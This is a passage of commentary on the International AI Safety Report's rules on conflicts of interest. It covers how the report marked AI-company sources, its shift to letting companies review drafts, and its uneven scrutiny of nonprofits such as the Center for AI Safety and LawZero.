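The exclusion was never complete. Governments chose the members of the Expert Advisory Panel, and Japan's nominee, Hiroaki Kitano, worked for Sony. The team also relied heavily on research by AI companies. It marked a source with an asterisk if an AI company had published it, or if it was a preprint and at least half its authors worked for one. It did not mark papers in journals or conference proceedings, so OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 and the *Nature* article on Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 have no asterisk.

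Bengio then reversed the exclusion, on the grounds that companies had driven most of the recent progress and were also researching how to reduce risks. By 2026, 18 companies were reviewing drafts. This was sensible because companies know things about their models that nobody else does, and a reviewer can be overruled. The edition also names about 30 civil society reviewers and counts NASSCOM, the Indian technology industry's trade association, among them.

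The report never applied the same test to nonprofits. The interim edition excluded company staff, but its team gave special thanks to Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm was then sponsoring SB 1047. The asterisk was only for companies, so a preprint written entirely by campaigners would not have carried one.

There are reasons to treat AI companies and nonprofits differently. An AI company may gain or lose billions from regulation, and it controls much of the evidence, while most nonprofits have small budgets and no product. But a nonprofit can also depend on a particular answer, as LawZero does. The 2024 policy would have barred the president of a firm that sold AI guardrails from commenting on a draft of the Report. By 2026 he could have commented, as other companies could, but it is hard to imagine ministers letting him approve the final text.
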